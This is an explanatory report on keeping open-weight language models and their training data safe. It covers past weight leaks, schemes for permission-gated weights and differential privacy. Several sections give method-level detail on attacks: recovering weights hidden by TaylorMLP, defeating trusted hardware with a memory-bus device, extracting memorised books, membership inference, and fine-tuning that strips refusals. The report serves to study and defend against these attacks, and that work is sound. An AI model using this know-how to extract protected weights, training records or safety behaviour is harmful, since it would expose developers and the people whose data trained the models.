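Two well-known leaks show how such arrangements fail. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta said it would decide case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model files on the forum 4chan.

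In a statement to The Verge, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its release strategy. It did not name a leaker in the statement. By mid-March, volunteers had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice against a tool that downloaded the leaked weights. GitHub could take down the tool, but the weights were already on other people's computers.

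The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a compressed model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and users began to suspect it was Mistral's. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers. He suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

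By Mensch's account, the leak came from an employee of a customer Mistral had chosen, so nobody had to break into Mistral. The company had not chosen each of the customer's employees. RAND's scale does not require protection against insiders until SL3, so a company could be well defended against ordinary hackers and still have a leak of this kind.

Mensch also said that Mistral had watermarked the leaked version. A developer can use watermarks to give each recipient a slightly different copy and record who got which. If a copy turns up in public, the developer can use its mark to find out whose it was. Recipients who know this may take more care.

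The mark would identify the recipient's copy, but not necessarily the person responsible, who could be an employee or a hacker who stole the file. It also helps only if the developer can examine the leaked copy, and a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would have no reason to publish them. Individual marks also give each copy a different hash, so the developer has to sign each one separately.

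The developer also cannot use a mark to get the file back. Mistral knew within days where Miqu had come from, but people kept downloading the model and building others from it.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

A leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. Suppose a developer gives the weights to *n* recipients, and each has the same probability *p* of leaking them before the planned publication date. If the recipients act independently, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

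If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 recipients, about 10% with 100, and about 1% with ten. How careful recipients are matters as much as how many there are, since 100 recipients with a 1% chance each would also bring the overall risk to 63%.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it would differ between recipients. A company with hundreds of employees who can open the file is more likely to leak it than a research group of three. *p* also rises the longer the restricted stage lasts. Leaks may not be independent either, since many recipients could store their copies with the same cloud company and lose them in one break-in.

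The calculation explains why a gated download for thousands of people cannot keep a file secret for long, even if almost all of them are honest.

### Identity checks and licence terms

Identity checks work best on people who have something to lose. A company that has signed a contract in its own name risks a lawsuit if it leaks the weights, and a researcher who leaks one model may not get access to the next. Checks can also deter casual misuse by people who don't want to leave a record. They do less against someone with a false identity or a stolen account, especially if nobody reads the applications.

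They also shut out people with good reasons to use the model. LLaMA's application process favoured researchers with institutional backing, which made it harder for independent researchers to take part. Z.ai made a similar complaint about Anthropic's restricted cyber model, Mythos, arguing that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools that volunteer software developers and small security teams also need.

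*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. They can enforce this rule because they host the models. If a developer distributes the weights, one unrestricted copy makes the checks pointless, because later users don't have to apply.

A licence has a similar weakness. To enforce it, the developer has to find whoever broke it, and an anonymous leaker may be in a country where a lawsuit is impractical. The terms can also get lost by accident. Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload derivatives to model hubs.

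Z.ai did not try to use GLM-5.3's licence to control who received the model. The licence follows the permissive MIT text almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post, and it lets users redistribute and fine-tune the weights. The one added condition applies to companies that offer the model as a service. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that these companies need a security review only if their annual revenue exceeds $10 billion. The condition could influence how the largest cloud companies host GLM-5.3, but it places no duty on anyone who runs a private copy, including criminals.

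### What a delay is worth

Even if everyone gets GLM-5.3's weights eventually, two weeks of restricted access can give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

The best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic hosts and made available only to trusted cyber defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start before attackers had similar models. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months later. The vulnerability count is Anthropic's own, and some of the flaws may not have been fixed yet, but defenders clearly did a lot of work during that time.

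Z.ai's delay was much shorter, at two weeks. It added little because defenders already had months of warning from the cyber lag that AISI measured.

Two weeks is also short compared with the time repairs take. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. On 18 August it had disclosed 53 of 2,436 and was keeping the rest under embargo, according to noze's earlier post *GLM-5.3* (2026). Under an embargo, the finder withholds the details while the software's makers work on a fix, often for up to 90 days. Z.ai published the weights ten days after that count. Some of the flaws may have had a fix by then, but a fix protects only people who have installed it.

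A longer delay would have given defenders more time, but only those with access could have used the model to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models, and that every increase in access also gives more people the ability to misuse them. It says the stages have to move quickly because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

The damage from a leak depends on whether and when the developer planned to publish the weights. If one of Z.ai's partners had leaked GLM-5.3 on the tenth day of early access, defenders would have lost four days. If someone leaked a model that its developer had decided never to publish, attackers would gain a tool they might otherwise have waited months to get from another developer.

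## Can weights be shared in a form that runs only with permission?

A leaked copy would do less harm if it ran only with the developer's permission. Researchers have explored four main ways to achieve this. A developer can transform the weights so that they are hard to reconstruct, confine them to trusted hardware, keep some of the model's layers on its own server, or use encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Trusted hardware is the furthest along, and it already runs sizeable language models with a modest loss of speed, though someone with physical access to the machine can attack it. Researchers have broken the best-known transformation, splitting the layers has had little security testing, and computing on encrypted weights works only for small models.

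### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects weights stored on a disk or sent over the internet. If a developer sends encrypted weights to a partner, a thief who steals the partner's disk but not the key cannot use the weights.

Encryption protects the weights only until the partner runs the model. To produce an answer, a processor multiplies and adds the weights, which requires their real values. Wang, Chuang and colleagues point out in *Taylor Unswift* (2024) that a model cannot run on weights encrypted with standard methods such as AES. The partner has to decrypt them first, which leaves an unencrypted copy in the computer's memory that anyone who controls the computer can save. Requiring a password every time the program starts doesn't help much, because the partner can enter it once and save a copy that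 needs no password.

Ordinary encryption therefore stops outsiders but not the recipient, and vetting cannot rule out a careless or dishonest recipient.

### Transformed weights

Wang and colleagues proposed TaylorMLP, a method that hides some of a model's weights but still lets people run the model. They intended the protected model as a kind of trial version that a company could download and test on private data before deciding whether to apply to the developer for the normal weights.

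The method changes the MLP layers, which hold a large share of the weights in a typical language model. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one table of weights, puts each result through a fixed curve called an activation function, and multiplies the results by a second table. TaylorMLP hides much of the second table. It replaces the curve with a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a curve near a chosen point. The user's computer then calculates each output *y* as

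*y* ≈ ⟨Θ₀, 1⟩ + ⟨Θ₁, *z* − *z*₀⟩ + ⟨Θ₂, (*z* − *z*₀)²⟩ + … + ⟨Θ_N, (*z* − *z*₀)ᴺ⟩

Here *z* is the list of numbers that comes out of the first table, and *z*₀ is the chosen point. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The developer publishes the lists Θ₀ to Θ_N, which combine the hidden weights with the shape of the curve at *z*₀. The user can calculate the output from these lists without having the hidden weights.

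A higher *N* makes the model more accurate but slower. TaylorMLP hid 1.31 billion of the 8 billion weights in Llama-3-8B, the largest model tested. With *N* = 0, the model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 44.0% to 20.7%. With *N* = 4, the score returned to 44.0%, but each token took 4.3 times as long to generate as with the original model. Mistral-7B needed *N* = 8 to match its original scores closely, and took 8.7 times as long.

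Wang and colleagues present this delay as an advantage because it discourages large-scale use without permission. It would be a real nuisance for a company with thousands of customers, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer can wait for it.

They also claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the hidden weights. To test this, they replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to retrain them. After fine-tuning on the benchmarks, Mistral-7B averaged 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. An attempt to train the missing part of Llama-3-8B on the original model's outputs also failed. But neither test used the published lists, which a real attacker would also have.

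### Testing whether a protected release is secure

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argued that methods like TaylorMLP lacked a precise definition of security. They took one from cryptography, where researchers often define security as a game. The developer trains a model, makes a protected version and gives it to an attacker. The method is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible advantage in the game. Yang and colleagues defined three games:

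- **Weight recovery:** the attacker wins by producing weights that are practically the same as the originals.
- **Efficient inference:** the attacker also gets an input, and wins by finding the model's output with less computation than the protected version needs.
- **Indistinguishability:** the attacker sees two different original models, trained on the same data, and a protected version of one of them. They win by working out which one it came from.

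An attacker can win the indistinguishability game half the time by guessing. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's advantage as 2 × |P − ½|, where P is the probability of a correct answer. The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for one who always answers correctly.

Recovering the weights is the hardest of the three attacks, so a secure method should at least prevent it. An attacker who recovers the weights can also tell which model they came from and run them at full speed. Yang and colleagues proved that a method that fails to prevent weight recovery also fails the other two tests, provided the recovery takes little enough computation. The reverse is not true, since an attacker might, for example, speed up a protected model by compressing it without learning the original weights.

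TaylorMLP failed to prevent weight recovery. Yang and colleagues applied it to six models from the OPT and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and then recovered 99.76% to 100% of the weights it had transformed. They counted a weight as recovered if their estimate was within 1% of its true value, and most of the errors were far smaller. Recovery for the largest model took less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22. The researchers did not run the rebuilt models on benchmarks.

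The attack works because TaylorMLP has no secret key. Each hidden weight affects several of the published numbers through known formulas, and together those numbers contain enough information to recover the weights. Raising *N* to make the model more accurate, or slower, means publishing more of these numbers. AES also uses a public formula, but reversing it requires a key that the attacker doesn't have.

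Yang and colleagues recommend that designers of future methods state exactly which attackers they want to stop, then prove that breaking the method would require solving a problem cryptographers already consider hard. Even with a proof, they recommend having people try to break the method.

Even if a method had such a proof, a user who can run the protected model as often as they like could still train a new model on its answers.

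### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is hardware that keeps code and data encrypted and hidden from the machine's owner while they are in use. It usually protects a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the machines. A developer could use the same hardware to protect its weights from the people who run them.

Suppose a hospital downloads an encrypted model, and the developer keeps the key. One run could go as follows:

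1. The hospital starts software that the developer has approved, in a protected area of a server's memory. It also switches the server's GPU, the chip that does most of the calculation, into its confidential mode.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads and puts the hash in a report. It signs the report with a key that the chip's maker vouches for, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own. This step is called attestation.
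3. The developer's server checks the signatures and compares the hash with its list of approved software. It also looks for a random number that it has just sent, so that the hospital cannot reuse an old report.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the decryption key. It encrypts the key so that only the software in the protected area can read it.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
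6. The hospital's staff send prompts and get answers. When the machine shuts down, the decrypted weights disappear, and the next run needs the developer's permission again.

This would give the developer back some of the controls a host has. The developer could ban a user by refusing the next request for a key, and the approved software could stop working after a set time. The developer could also build input and output filters into the software. Removing them would change the software's hash, so the server would not release the key.

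The developer still depends on the chipmakers, and on its own software having no flaw that lets a user read the weights. Attestation confirms which software is running but not whether it is safe. The hospital has to trust that the software won't send patient records to the developer, although the hospital could disconnect the machine from the internet once the key has arrived.

Few AI chips support trusted execution. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) compared ten and listed it for only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200. Nvidia's older A100 and AMD's MI300 lacked it. Nvidia has since added it to the B200. Someone who runs open models on a laptop would need to buy or rent a different machine.

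Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an H100 produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported a loss of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, also on an H100, and users waited about 21% to 30% longer for an answer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% on a B200 with well-chosen settings, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but their comparison looks sound because they ran the same machine with the protection on and off.

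Differences in workload can help explain why these results vary. Asad and Grunseid report that the calculation itself runs at normal speed. The extra time is spent on exchanges between the processor and the GPU, and on encrypted traffic between GPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the loss of speed on an H200 is high for short inputs handled a few at a time, and shrinks as the inputs and batches grow, because the GPU then spends more of its time calculating. A busy server with many users would therefore lose less speed than a machine that answers one doctor's short questions.

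The models in these tests were much smaller than the leading open ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion, but on Intel processors without a GPU. GLM-5.3 is more than ten times as large as the biggest of these. Even at one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of at least ten 80-gigabyte H100s, which would constantly have to exchange encrypted data. Tse and colleagues call this kind of control promising but say nobody has yet demonstrated it at frontier scale.

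Physical attacks are a more serious problem than speed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted hardware in recent Intel and AMD servers. For less than $1,000, they built a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys, including ones that Intel machines use for attestation. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. In the hospital example, the developer's server would then send its decryption key to an unprotected machine, whose operator could read the key and the weights.

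Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats this hardware is meant to stop. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but it is a much bigger gap for a developer whose weights sit in a stranger's server room. With thousands of recipients, only one has to succeed in extracting the weights. The protection is stronger if recipients rent confidential machines from a cloud company the developer trusts, because recipients then have no physical access to the hardware.

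### Locking a model to particular chips

Clifford and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tie a model to hardware without a trusted execution environment, using small differences between chips.

In a method called hard locking, a program measures some property of the chip and turns the result into an encryption key. One version counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. Another uses the rounding errors in a chip's arithmetic. A third reads the pattern that appears in a chip's memory when it is switched on, which depends on tiny manufacturing variations and can identify a single device. The weights file stays encrypted on disk, and the right chip can produce the key to unlock it.

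The strength of the lock depends on how hard the measurement is to guess. The clock count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Based on Clifford and colleagues' timings, one processor could try all of them in less than four days on their small test model with plain AES encryption. The memory pattern has more than 256 bits, which gives too many possible values to try.

The paper tests hard locking only on ResNet18, an image model with a little over 10 million weights. The model classified 95.4% of test images correctly with the right key and 10% with a wrong key, the same as random guessing. Unlocking took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model loaded and did not slow it down after that.

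Soft locking leaves the model readable but makes it work badly on other hardware. For example, the developer can fine-tune a model so that its accuracy drops sharply when someone removes a quarter of its weights to make it run efficiently on another chip. Accuracy fell by 83 percentage points in one version of ResNet18. But an attacker with suitable data can retrain the model, and some of the locked models recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data.

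Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of these locks provides security on its own. They designed the locks to stop an attacker who has the locked file but not the authorised chip. A leak like LLaMA's would do less harm if the leaker shared only the locked file. But the weights have to be unlocked in memory to run, so a dishonest employee of an approved recipient could copy them from there. Honest users could also lose access after a driver update or as a chip ages. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help safety only in niche applications.

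### Keeping some layers on the developer's server

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In split deployment, the user runs some of the layers and the developer runs the rest. The user's machine sends its intermediate results to the developer's server, which runs its own layers and sends the results back. Because the user has only some of the layers, they can't run the full model without the server.

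The developer can ban a user or withdraw the whole model by switching off its own part. It can also count requests, although it would see lists of numbers instead of readable prompts.

Communicating with the server delays every token. A language model writes one token at a time and needs each one before it can start on the next, so the delays add up. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication alone adds 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. Casper and colleagues consider some overhead unavoidable and call for models that send less information or fewer messages.

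The method's security depends on how hard it is to replace the missing layers. An attacker can try to reconstruct them or train substitutes that produce the same outputs. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models. Keeping more layers private should make an attack harder, but the developer then has to do more of the computing, and the arrangement starts to resemble ordinary hosting. Nobody yet understands well how the difficulty of an attack depends on the model's size, its architecture or the share of it that stays private.

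Most research on split models had aims other than protecting weights, such as running a large model on a small device or hiding users' inputs from the developer. Early work on splitting large language models has not measured how the choice of split affects the risk of weight theft. The size of the largest split model would therefore be a poor measure of how well splitting protects weights.

### Computing on encrypted weights

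Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. If someone encrypts 3 and 4 with a suitable method, another person can combine the two encrypted values into an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. More advanced methods support both addition and multiplication, which together are enough in principle to run a neural network.

Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could use this for a restricted release. The developer would publish an encrypted model, but only the developer could encrypt inputs. A user would send each input to the developer's API, get it back encrypted, and run the model on their own machine. The answer would also be encrypted. In a standard system, anyone who can decrypt the answer can also decrypt the weights, so the developer would have to decrypt the answer for the user.

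The developer would not need to trust the user or a chipmaker, because the protection is mathematical, but the user would have to show their data to the developer.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. According to Yang and colleagues, homomorphic encryption and related methods require orders of magnitude more computation than running a model normally. PUMA, a related system that splits the calculation between several parties so that none of them sees everything, needed about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary Llama-3-8B took 0.031 seconds, roughly 10,000 times less, although the hardware was different.

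According to Casper and colleagues, current systems for homomorphic encryption can in practice handle only models with tens of millions of weights. GLM-5.3 is about 15,000 times larger than a model with 50 million weights. The smallest language model that Yang and colleagues used against TaylorMLP has 125 million weights, which is also above that range.

### Is such a release still open?

Casper and colleagues do not count split deployment, hardware locking or homomorphic encryption as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. The same reasoning applies to trusted hardware if the developer can refuse the key, since people may be able to download the encrypted file freely but still need the developer's permission to run the model.

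The designs differ in which benefits of open weights they keep.

| Design | Data stays with the user | Works offline | User can inspect the weights | User can modify the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TaylorMLP, if it had worked | Yes | Yes | Only those it does not hide | Only the parts it does not hide |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | Only between key requests | No | Only as the approved software allows |
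| Hardware locking | Yes | Yes | On authorised hardware | On authorised hardware |
| Split deployment | Partly, since intermediate results leave the machine | No | Only the local layers | Only the local layers |
| Homomorphic encryption with a developer's API | No | No | No | No |

Trusted hardware would suit a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own premises and doesn't need to change the model. It would not suit a business that chose open weights so that no supplier could take the model away, because the developer's server would stop releasing keys if the developer closed down or lost interest.

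Researchers who need direct access to the weights would lose more. A developer could let them run approved experiments inside the protected hardware, but the developer would then decide which experiments to allow.

Modification is the hardest benefit of open weights to keep. Fine-tuning a model for a neglected language and fine-tuning it to remove its refusals both require the ability to change its behaviour. A developer could offer fine-tuning inside trusted hardware and screen the training data, as it can on its own servers. But even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the developer would also have to test each fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it.

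These designs are therefore more an alternative to hosted access than to full publication. The case for trusted hardware is strongest during early access, when a developer shares weights with a few partners who have confidential data. The approved software could stop working the day early access ends, so the developer would not have to rely on a promise to delete the files. A partner could still attack the hardware, but that takes more effort and intent than copying a file.

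## What does differential privacy guarantee for a published model?

Differential privacy limits in advance how much anyone with a model's full published weights can learn from them about a single training record. The limit gets much weaker when the same information appears in several records. Differential privacy also does not stop people from using the model's general knowledge to draw conclusions about someone.

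### What people have recovered from ordinary models

Developers train most open-weight models without differential privacy. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 open models.

Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is normally tiny. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. Anyone with the weights can calculate this probability in a single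 run, without generating a thousand samples.

Llama models were also tested on books published after their training, to check that the threshold ruled out lucky guesses. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations fell below the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from the wider collection of books, but the share varied widely between books. Extractable passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and less than 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. When Cooper and colleagues gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a program to supply the chapter headings, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book.

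A failed attack does not prove that a text is missing from the weights. Researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

These figures are clear evidence that weights can hold long passages word for word. They do not measure how often a model memorises someone's address, because novels are not private and few personal records appear in as many places as Harry Potter.

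In membership inference, an attacker tries only to find out whether a given record was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients of an HIV clinic.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known attacks on language models they had trained themselves. To infer whether a record was in the target model's training data, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group is closer to the target model in how well it predicts the record. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, and settled on 128 reference models for each attack.

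The researchers measured success by the chance that the attack would rank a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. When the models saw each text once, and the researchers matched the amount of text to the model's size by a standard rule, the figure stayed below 70% at every size. Under other training conditions, the attack did better. It reached about 75% against a model with 140 million weights that saw each text once but trained on about 1 million texts, instead of the 7 million given by the rule. It reached about 80% against a model of the same size trained for ten passes through the full 7 million.

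For one model, 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently marked as members were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Repeating this attack on a leading open model would take a great deal of compute, because each reference model would need training similar to the target's. But someone may find an attack that needs less compute after the weights are published. Differential privacy offers a proof that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

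### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity*. Later that year Dwork and other researchers relaxed the definition slightly. In the relaxed form, which is the usual one for neural networks, a training algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every pair of training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible results. In words:

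- *D* and *D*′ are two versions of the training data, one with a particular record and one without it.
- *M*(*D*) is the model that comes out of training on *D*. Training includes random choices, so the same data can lead to different weights.
- *S* is any collection of possible models, such as all those that would correctly complete "Anna's phone number is". The symbol ∈ means "is in".
- P is the probability of getting a model in that collection, given the random choices in training.
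- ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one record can change that probability. The number e is about 2.718, so the factor e^ε is 1.11 for an epsilon of 0.1 and 7.39 for an epsilon of 2.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

Suppose that without Anna's record, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that can output her number. With epsilon 0.1 and delta 0, including her record could raise that chance to at most 1.11%. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) notes that this comparison mimics an opt-out. With a small epsilon, Anna faces nearly the same risk as if she had withheld her record.

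Delta allows for rare failures. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* describes the relaxed definition as permitting some chance of a privacy loss above epsilon. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

Even a small delta can be harmful when there are many records. An algorithm that publishes each record with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise ignores its data, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a million. With 100 million records, it would publish about 100 of them. A sensible delta is therefore well below one divided by the number of records.

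### How DP-SGD trains a model

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced DP-SGD, which adapts stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. An unusual example, such as a phone number the model cannot predict, can have a large gradient and strongly shift the weights toward fitting it.

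DP-SGD limits that pull and hides what remains of it:

1. The program picks a random batch. Each example has the same small chance *q* of being in it.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*. If *C* is 1, an example with the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, contributes only (0.6, 0.8). A gradient shorter than 1 stays as it is.
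4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ × *C*. The developer chooses the noise level σ.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the weights.
6. A privacy accountant, which is a method of calculation, adds the step's privacy loss to a running total. The developer stops training before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon and delta.

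Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example moves the total by no more than *C*, so the developer knows how much noise it takes to hide the change. Without clipping, a single example could have a gradient large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

The random batches add protection because an attacker cannot tell which steps used a given example. According to *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026), this reduces each step's epsilon and delta roughly in proportion to *q*.

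Training takes thousands of steps, and each can leak a little. To total the leakage, Abadi and colleagues invented the moments accountant. For each step it calculates

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)]

Here L is the privacy loss, E is the average over possible results, and λ is a number that controls how heavily large losses count. The accountant uses the worst case over all pairs of training sets that differ in one record, and adds up the values of α for all steps. *DP-MAC* (2019) gives the formula that turns the total into a guarantee:

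δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε)

The developer picks an epsilon, and the formula gives the delta that goes with it.

The moments accountant gave a much lower epsilon for the same training because its proof was tighter. In Abadi and colleagues' example, each batch held 1% of the data, σ was 4 and delta was 0.00001. After 100 passes through the data, or 10,000 steps, epsilon was 9.34 under the best earlier method and 1.26 under the moments accountant. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. Four times as many steps roughly doubled the moments accountant's epsilon because the total grows with the square root of the number of steps.

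### Why the guarantee survives publication

The guarantee covers everything the algorithm outputs, which in an open release means the complete weights. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and already knows every other record in the training data. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every step, so a developer can also publish intermediate versions from the same training run without weakening the guarantee.

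Nothing people later do to the weights can weaken the guarantee, provided they don't use the original training data again. This property is called post-processing. To see why it holds, call the later change *f* and let *S* be any set of possible models. The changed model is in *S* exactly when the original model is one that *f* maps into *S*. Those original models also form a set, and the definition's limit already applies to every set. The changed model therefore has the same epsilon and delta as the original.

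Compression, editing and fine-tuning on unrelated data all count as post-processing, so they do not weaken a model's differential privacy guarantee. Fine-tuning can remove a downloaded model's refusals, but differential privacy is one of the few safeguards that a user cannot remove from open weights.

The guarantee covers only the original training data. If a company fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails, the people in the original data keep their protection, but the customers are protected only if the company also uses DP-SGD for the fine-tuning. Merging the model with one trained on the same data without differential privacy breaks the guarantee.

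A developer can weaken the protection by releasing several models trained on the same data. If it trains five versions separately, each with an epsilon of 2, someone who downloads all five can combine what they learn from each. Adding the five values gives a total epsilon of 10. Withdrawing the older versions does not lower that total.

Downloaders cannot confirm a differential privacy guarantee by inspecting the weights, because the guarantee concerns how the developer produced them. In principle, an ordinary training run could have produced the same file. A sufficiently successful attack would be strong evidence against the developer's claim, but a failed attack would not prove it. Users have to trust that the developer wrote and ran the training code correctly. A signed record of the training run could support that trust, if outsiders can also inspect the code.

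### What an epsilon of 2 allows

Take a model with an epsilon of 2 and a delta small enough to ignore. An attacker has a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of records that were not in the training data. Let *S* be all the models for which the test would flag Anna's record. If her record was not in the data, the chance of getting a model in *S* is 1%. If it was, the chance is at most

e² × 1% = 7.39 × 1% ≈ 7.4%

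No test with 1% false positives can therefore find more than about 7.4% of the members.

The test flags few records, but most of those it flags may be members. Suppose the attacker tries it on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. It could flag 74 members and 10 non-members, so 88% of the flagged records would be members. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the data could end up 88% sure. With an epsilon of 8, they could end up 99.97% sure.

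When Hayes and colleagues attacked models trained without differential privacy, 71% of the attack's most confident guesses were right. That is lower than the 88% allowed by an epsilon of 2, so the guarantee permits more leakage than one of the best known attacks found in that test. But the 88% is a ceiling for every attack on every record, and the 71% comes from a single attack on one small model. Real attacks on a differentially private model may stay far below 88%.

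The ceiling rises quickly if a record appears more than once. To compare data that contains two copies of Anna's record with data that contains none, one applies the definition twice, removing one copy each time. The two factors multiply, which doubles epsilon. Delta also grows, to δ × (1 + e^ε), or 8.4 times its original value in this example. The same test could now find up to

e⁴ × 1% ≈ 55%

of the members. This extension of the guarantee to several records is called group privacy. With three copies, the formula gives 403%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition in the other direction shows only that the test must miss at least 0.25% of members. With five copies, that falls to less than 0.005%, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

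This is the simplest bound, and a calculation specific to DP-SGD's noise can give a tighter one. But repetition also makes ordinary models memorise text, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of text that models memorise most easily. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce a few passages from one such book, including quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, probably because many websites contain those passages.

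### What counts as one record

A developer that uses differential privacy has to choose a privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record. It could be a sequence of tokens, a document or a person. An epsilon means little unless the developer also states the unit.

Developers usually cut their training text into sequences of a fixed length, so the sequence is the easiest unit to use. Google used it for VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy. But a long document can fill many sequences. Suppose a 10,000-token court file fills ten, and the epsilon for each is 2. A detail that appears in only one sequence has the full protection, but for the name of a witness who appears in all ten, the simple bound gives an epsilon of 20.

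Using the document as the unit would solve the problem for the court file, but not for a person who appears on many pages. A woman's home address might be in a business register, a leaked customer list and a dozen forum posts by someone harassing her, and unlike the text of Harry Potter, it could still be private. The developer would count these pages as separate documents and might not know that they concern the same woman.

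Source code has the same difficulty. A programmer may have pasted a password into 30 files of a project, and other people may have copied the whole project. The model's developer can delete identical files before training, but the password remains in the files that differ. The developer could also treat the project as one record, which would cover the repeats inside it but not the altered copies elsewhere.

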